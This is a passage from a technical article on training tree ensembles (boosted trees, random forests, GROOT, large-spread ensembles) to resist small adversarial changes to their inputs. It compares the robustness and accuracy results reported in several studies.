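Chen and colleagues changed only how XGBoost scores splits and kept its formula for leaf values, so their experiment is a fairly direct test of whether the choice of splits matters.

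### Distance gained and accuracy lost

The robust score increased the average largest-change distance on all eleven datasets that Chen and colleagues tried, eight of which are in the table. The normal and robust models had the same number of trees and the same maximum depth, except on cod-rna, where the robust trees were one level deeper.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ in training | Distance, normal → robust | Accuracy, normal → robust |
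|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.3 | 0.072 → 0.373 | 98.0% → 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 0.1 | 0.049 → 0.156 | 90.3% → 90.3% |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 0.060 → 0.139 | 77.3% → 78.6% |
| webspam | 0.05 | 0.024 → 0.049 | 99.2% → 98.3% |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 0.014 → 0.022 | 76.0% → 70.9% |
| covtype | 0.2 | 0.061 → 0.081 | 87.7% → 84.7% |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 0.053 → 0.062 | 96.5% → 88.0% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.047 → 0.054 | 98.0% → 95.9% |

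The higher accuracy on diabetes amounts to two more correct predictions among 154 patients. Robust training was a poor tradeoff on cod-rna, where accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points and distance increased by 16%.

These distances come from an attack that can miss the smallest successful change. Exact searches, where feasible, also showed larger average distances after robust training. For handwritten 2s and 6s, the exact average rose almost fivefold, from 0.064 to 0.315. The attack's estimate rose by a factor of only 2.4 because it had greatly overestimated the normal model's distance. The exact average rose from 0.034 to 0.054 on cod-rna and from 0.031 to 0.037 on ijcnn1.

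Andriushchenko and Hein later ran exact checks on the ten-class image models that Chen and colleagues had released. On MNIST, the robust model got 31.2% of the test images wrong if an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST it got 65.1% wrong at a limit of only 0.1, which is much worse than an average distance of 0.156 would suggest. (The released Fashion-MNIST model had an ordinary accuracy of 85.6%, not the published 90.3%, so it may not be the same model.)

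The same split rule worked in random forests. For a forest of 1,000 trees trained on the 2s and 6s, the exact average distance rose from 0.121 to 0.341 and accuracy from 98.3% to 98.6%.

### Why the digits gained so much

More than 80% of MNIST's pixel values are exactly 0 or 1, according to Andriushchenko and Hein. For a pixel that is nearly always black or white, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 split the images almost identically, so raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 barely reduces accuracy. A black pixel then has to change fifty times as much to cross the threshold.

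A feature whose values fill its whole range has no such gap. Any threshold on it lies close to some training examples, so a small change can move those examples across. To avoid this, robust training has to use another feature. MNIST has 784 features, and neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a substitute is often available. A substitute is less likely in cod-rna, which has only eight features.

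The training curves on cod-rna fit this account. With 20 trees, the robust model had an accuracy of 81.0% and an average distance of 0.077. With 200 trees, its accuracy was 92.5%, but its average distance was only 0.058, close to the normal model's 0.052. The model seems to have become more accurate partly by using splits close to the data. The chosen $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 was also nearly four times the 80-tree model's exact distance, so it may have been larger than the spacing of the data allowed.

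On covtype, most features are yes-or-no columns with a threshold at 0.5, which is already as far as possible from both values, so the new split rule can't improve those thresholds.

The amount of empty space around the useful thresholds probably matters more than whether the data are images. The gains on diabetes and webspam were larger than on the other tables, so large gains are possible on tabular data, even with few features.

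### A guarantee from each tree's worst leaf

Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees against a lower bound on the margin that an attacker can force. For an input $x$ with label $y$, they find the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and add up the results:

$$\tilde{G}(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,f_t(x+\delta)$$

If the worst leaves add up to a positive number, the prediction is safe, but a negative sum doesn't prove that an attack exists. In the loan model, a limit of 0.015 lets the attacker cross only the address threshold. The worst leaves are then +1.7, +1.5 and −1.5, which add up to +1.7, so the applicant's prediction is safe. At a limit of 0.025, the attacker can also cross the income threshold, and the sum falls to −1.6, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

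Adding up each tree's lowest score can be too pessimistic even when every tree has only one split. Suppose tree A gives −1 if income is below 0.60 and +1.5 otherwise, while tree B gives −1 if income is 0.64 or more and +1.5 otherwise. An applicant has an income of 0.62, which an attacker can change by at most 0.03. The attacker can push either tree to −1, so the lowest scores add up to −2. But no income is both below 0.60 and at least 0.64, so the lowest total the attacker can reach is +0.5.

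The exact method for one-split trees avoids this by grouping the trees by feature before taking the minimum. Trees A and B both depend only on income, so we can try each interval between their thresholds and record the lowest combined output, +0.5. Features can change independently, so adding the minimums for each feature gives the exact overall minimum. This method doesn't work for deeper trees, because a tree that tests both income and debt would belong to two groups.

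During training, Andriushchenko and Hein calculate this worst-case margin for every training example and choose each new split and its leaf values to reduce the loss at that margin. Unlike the four-case score, their method accounts for how exposed an example already is in earlier trees. They then prune each tree so that the bound on the training loss always falls.

The robust error is the share of test inputs that a model gets wrong either unchanged or after some change of at most $\varepsilon$. The table gives the ordinary error and then the robust error, both in percent, for boosted trees of depth 4.

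| Dataset ($\varepsilon$) | Normal | Altered examples added | Four-case score | Worst-leaf bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (0.3) | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| diabetes (0.05) | 22.7 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| cod-rna (0.025) | 3.4 / 41.6 | 10.9 / 24.8 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 6.9 / 21.3 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 (0.3) | 0.4 / 89.6 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
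| Fashion-MNIST, sandal or sneaker (0.1) | 1.7 / 99.8 | 5.5 / 14.1 | 3.1 / 13.2 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
| Speed limit or roadworks sign (8 grey levels) | 0.9 / 6.0 | 1.0 / 8.4 | 1.5 / 9.7 | 2.6 / 4.7 |

The traffic signs are an exception. The normal model was already hard to fool at that limit, and training with the four-case score produced a model that was easier to fool. A split rule that considers one node at a time can evidently produce a less robust ensemble than ordinary training.

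The distribution of thresholds gives the most direct evidence about the cause. In the normal model for 2s and 6s, almost all thresholds were very close to 0 or 1, where most of the pixel values are. In the model trained with the worst-leaf bound, they were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and changing a black or white pixel by at most 0.3 cannot move it past any of those. The model trained on altered examples fell in between, with many thresholds in the middle of the range but quite a few still near 0 and 1. Its robust error, 15.1%, was also between those of the other two models.

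Robust training also changed which features the trees used. The robust digit models relied more on pixels near the border, and the robust breast-cancer model used features such as texture, area and concave points less often. So the improvement can't all come from moving thresholds on the same features.

On all ten digits, at a limit of 0.3, these trees had a robust error of 12.5%. For three specially trained neural networks, the guaranteed upper bounds on that error ranged from 8.1% to 26.9%. Tree ensembles therefore need not be as fragile as those Kantchelian and colleagues tested in 2016, at least on digits. On small colour photographs, where single pixels mean less, the trees' robust error was 74.7%.

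### GROOT forests and the cost of training

GROOT, which Vos and Verwer introduced in 2021, applies the same idea to random forests. At each node it finds the best split assuming an attacker will shift the examples, and it evaluates each candidate threshold in constant time. In tests by Devos and colleagues on handwritten 2s and 4s, GROOT's median was 0.4, about forty times the ordinary forest's.

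Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight training methods on six tabular datasets. They tuned each method, including the $\varepsilon$ used in training, for both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. The table shows both accuracies in percent for five methods. The last column is a version of Andriushchenko and Hein's method with one-split trees.

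| Dataset (size of attack) | Forest | GROOT forest | Boosting | Boosting, four-case score | Boosting, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (0.00015) | 77 / 10 | 77 / 76 | 76 / 3 | 74 / 41 | 78 / 78 |
| Malware (0.007) | 58 / 41 | 59 / 58 | 56 / 45 | 59 / 46 | 60 / 60 |
| Ionosphere (0.04) | 92 / 83 | 94 / 92 | 85 / 80 | 91 / 80 | 92 / 90 |
| German credit (0.06) | 73 / 70 | 70 / 69 | 69 / 66 | 73 / 70 | 73 / 72 |
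| Adult (0.0033) | 85 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 81 / 81 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |

Robust training can help as much on tables as it did on MNIST, as the fraud data show. Changes of 0.015% of each feature's range ruined the ordinary models' accuracy, but the GROOT forest lost one percentage point and was just as accurate on unaltered data. When $\varepsilon$ is this small, a model needs only a tiny gap around each threshold to resist the changes.

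That result is odd because Gerlach and colleagues had set the attack size to fool an ordinary forest on about 10% of the inputs it classified correctly, yet the forest in the final comparison was fooled on about 87%. Either forests trained on this table differ enormously, or many predictions flip at almost exactly the same attack size, so a small difference between forests determines whether the attack changes them.

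The four-case score did little to improve boosting on the malware and ionosphere data, and Gerlach and colleagues say they don't know why. The training $\varepsilon$ was set by tuning, so it may sometimes have been too small to matter. On the German credit and Adult data, ordinary forests did about as well as the robust ones, so careful tuning alone may give enough robustness on such tables.

Training time varied far more than accuracy did. On the fraud table, which the study had cut to 10,000 rows, an ordinary forest took 0.3 seconds to train, GROOT took 2.5 seconds and the guaranteed method took 47 minutes. In the worst case, the guaranteed method's training time grows with the square of the number of examples, so ten times as much data could take a hundred times as long. Another method, Treant, took 48 minutes on ionosphere, which has only 351 rows.

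Checking robustness takes time on top of training, and tuning repeats the check for every setting. GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train.

### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

A small change to a feature can have a large effect if many trees have thresholds close together on it, as in the earlier model with a hundred thresholds within 0.01 of each other. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) prevent this with "large-spread" ensembles, where thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than $2k$ apart, and $k$ is the largest change the attacker can make. A feature's value can't be within $k$ of thresholds in two different trees, so an attacker who changes one feature can affect at most one tree.

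The rule makes the worst-leaf sum exact under the largest-change norm. No two trees require conflicting changes to the same feature, so the attacker can reach every tree's worst leaf at once, and checking an input takes time proportional to the size of the model. Under the other three norms, checking remains NP-hard because changes to all features count toward a shared limit, and the attacker must choose which trees to target.

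To train such a model, Calzavara and colleagues changed LightGBM so that once a tree has split on a feature at some threshold, later trees can't split on that feature at a nearby threshold. With $k = 0.01$, no more than 50 trees can split on the same feature. Training may run out of permitted splits, but under the largest-change norm, accuracy was still 97% to 99% on two image tasks and webspam, the same as for ordinary boosting.

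Under that norm, the large-spread models were harder to fool on handwritten 2s and 6s. With changes limited to 0.03, the large-spread model withstood every attack on 97% of test images. The ordinary model did so on at most 95%, though the exact figure is unknown because the verifier ran out of time on some images. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage was certain only at the smallest of three limits. On webspam, with changes limited to 0.0008, the large-spread model withstood every attack on 96% of test inputs, while the ordinary model's figure could be anywhere from 61% to 97%.

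The benefit for digits is much larger when the size of an attack is measured by the number of features changed. Here an altered feature can take any value, so the separation rule lets each feature appear in only one tree. When an attacker could change three pixels, the ordinary model for 2s and 6s withstood the attack on at most 65% of images, compared with 96% for the large-spread model. Both models were 99% accurate. Fashion-MNIST showed no such benefit, with 86% for the ordinary model and 85% for the large-spread model.

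This pattern makes sense if ensembles are fragile both when different trees' thresholds on the same pixel sit close together and when thresholds sit close to the data. An attacker limited to a few pixels needs each one to switch many trees, and separating the trees' thresholds prevents this. But separation doesn't keep thresholds away from the data, so an attacker who can nudge every pixel can still switch many trees by using a different pixel for each, as in the earlier example with fifty features. Calzavara and colleagues describe any robustness as a possible by-product of their method, not its goal.

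### Training on altered examples

Another approach keeps the split rule unchanged and adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Kantchelian and colleagues tried this in 2016 on handwritten 2s and 6s. In each boosting round they altered all 11,876 training images, changing up to 28 pixels in each by any amount, to lower the current model's margin as far as a fast search could. They then trained the next tree on both the originals and the altered copies. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images.

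The resulting model made four errors on the 1,990 test images instead of five. Fooling it required changing more pixels than fooling any of the seven original models, but under the other three norms it was much easier to fool than the ordinary boosted model.

The exact search had not finished after a day, so the comparison uses the best attacks found within an hour, which can only overestimate the distance. The decline under three norms is therefore certain and may be larger than reported, but some of the gain against few-pixel changes could come from the unfinished search.

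Chen and colleagues suggest that augmenting the training data with adversarial examples failed because a boosted model keeps its early trees. Those trees never train on the adversarial examples from later rounds, so they remain vulnerable. This could explain why augmentation helped little, but not why it made things worse.

The kind of change used in training may explain that better. To withstand large changes to a few pixels, a model can spread its score over many pixels, so that no single pixel matters much. But such training doesn't stop the model from testing whether each of those pixels is slightly above black. The model would then resemble the fifty-feature example, which withstands a change to any one feature but is fooled when every feature shifts a little. Nobody seems to have checked this by comparing the thresholds of the two 2016 models.

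Andriushchenko and Hein's results support this reading. When they added examples made under the largest-change norm to the training data, robust error under that norm fell on most datasets, including from 89.6% to 15.1% for 2s and 6s. However, the worst-leaf bound did better on every dataset, and augmentation worked only with very small models. When the number of trees was chosen using held-out data, augmentation used six trees for the digits, compared with 88 for the worst-leaf bound, and only one for diabetes.

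Augmentation also helps neural networks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* trained a small network on data that included 20% slope-based adversarial examples, made with changes of 0.05 standard deviations. On phishing and network-traffic data, the robustness index rose by about 0.08 to 0.12 and ordinary accuracy fell by 2% to 4%. A network can adjust all its weights in response to each new example, but boosting can't change the trees it has already built.

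### What else changed

Robust training often came with deeper trees. Chen and colleagues raised the depth from 4 to 6 for the 2s and 6s, and Kantchelian and colleagues made the same change. But depth can't explain most of the improvement. Andriushchenko and Hein trained normal and robust models of equal depth on these digits, and robust training reduced the robust error from 100% to 4.8% at depth 2, from 89.6% to 3.8% at depth 4, and from 95.1% to 3.0% at depth 8.

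Lower accuracy is a more serious complication, because a model that has learned less may be robust partly for that reason. A model that always predicts the same class, for example, can't be fooled at all. Comparing models of similar accuracy reduces this problem. On covtype, the robust model with 200 trees had an accuracy of 89.4% and an average distance of 0.073, while the normal model with 100 trees had 89.1% and 0.060. The robust model still had an advantage, but a smaller one than when both models had the same number of trees. On MNIST, the robust model had an advantage after only 20 trees, with an average distance of 0.330 compared with 0.033 for the normal model. Their accuracies were 96.4% and 96.6%.

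Robust scores also regularize the model. They are never higher than the ordinary gain, so fewer splits are worth making and the model has less opportunity to fit chance patterns. In Chen and colleagues' tests on single decision trees, robust training raised the number of correct predictions on the ionosphere dataset from 65 to 69 out of 70, which suggests that the ordinary tree had overfitted. But making trees shallower, a common form of regularization, still left normal MNIST models far less robust than the robustly trained ones.

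Robust training probably lowers confidence too, because robust splits leave more leaves that mix classes. Andriushchenko and Hein also capped every leaf value at 1. Their robust breast-cancer model has 46 trees, each scaled down by a learning rate of 0.01, so its score can't exceed 0.46. With the conversion that suits their loss function, that is a confidence of at most about 72%. Yet on 93% of test inputs, no change of up to 0.3 can fool the model. The lower confidence can't be the cause of this robustness, because scaling down all the leaf values by the same factor lowers confidence without moving the decision boundary.

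Some faults remain after robust training. In Chandra and colleagues' ijcnn1 comparison, the robustly trained model had fewer robustness violations than the ordinary one but about as many glitches. Placing splits away from the training points may do little for regions that contain no such points.

A more direct experiment would avoid most of these complications. Someone could take a finished MNIST model and move every threshold near 0 or 1 to the middle of the range, leaving the tree structure, features and leaf values unchanged. Accuracy might drop slightly, because images with faint grey pixels would sometimes reach different leaves. An exact search before and after the change would show how much of the gain comes from the position of the thresholds.
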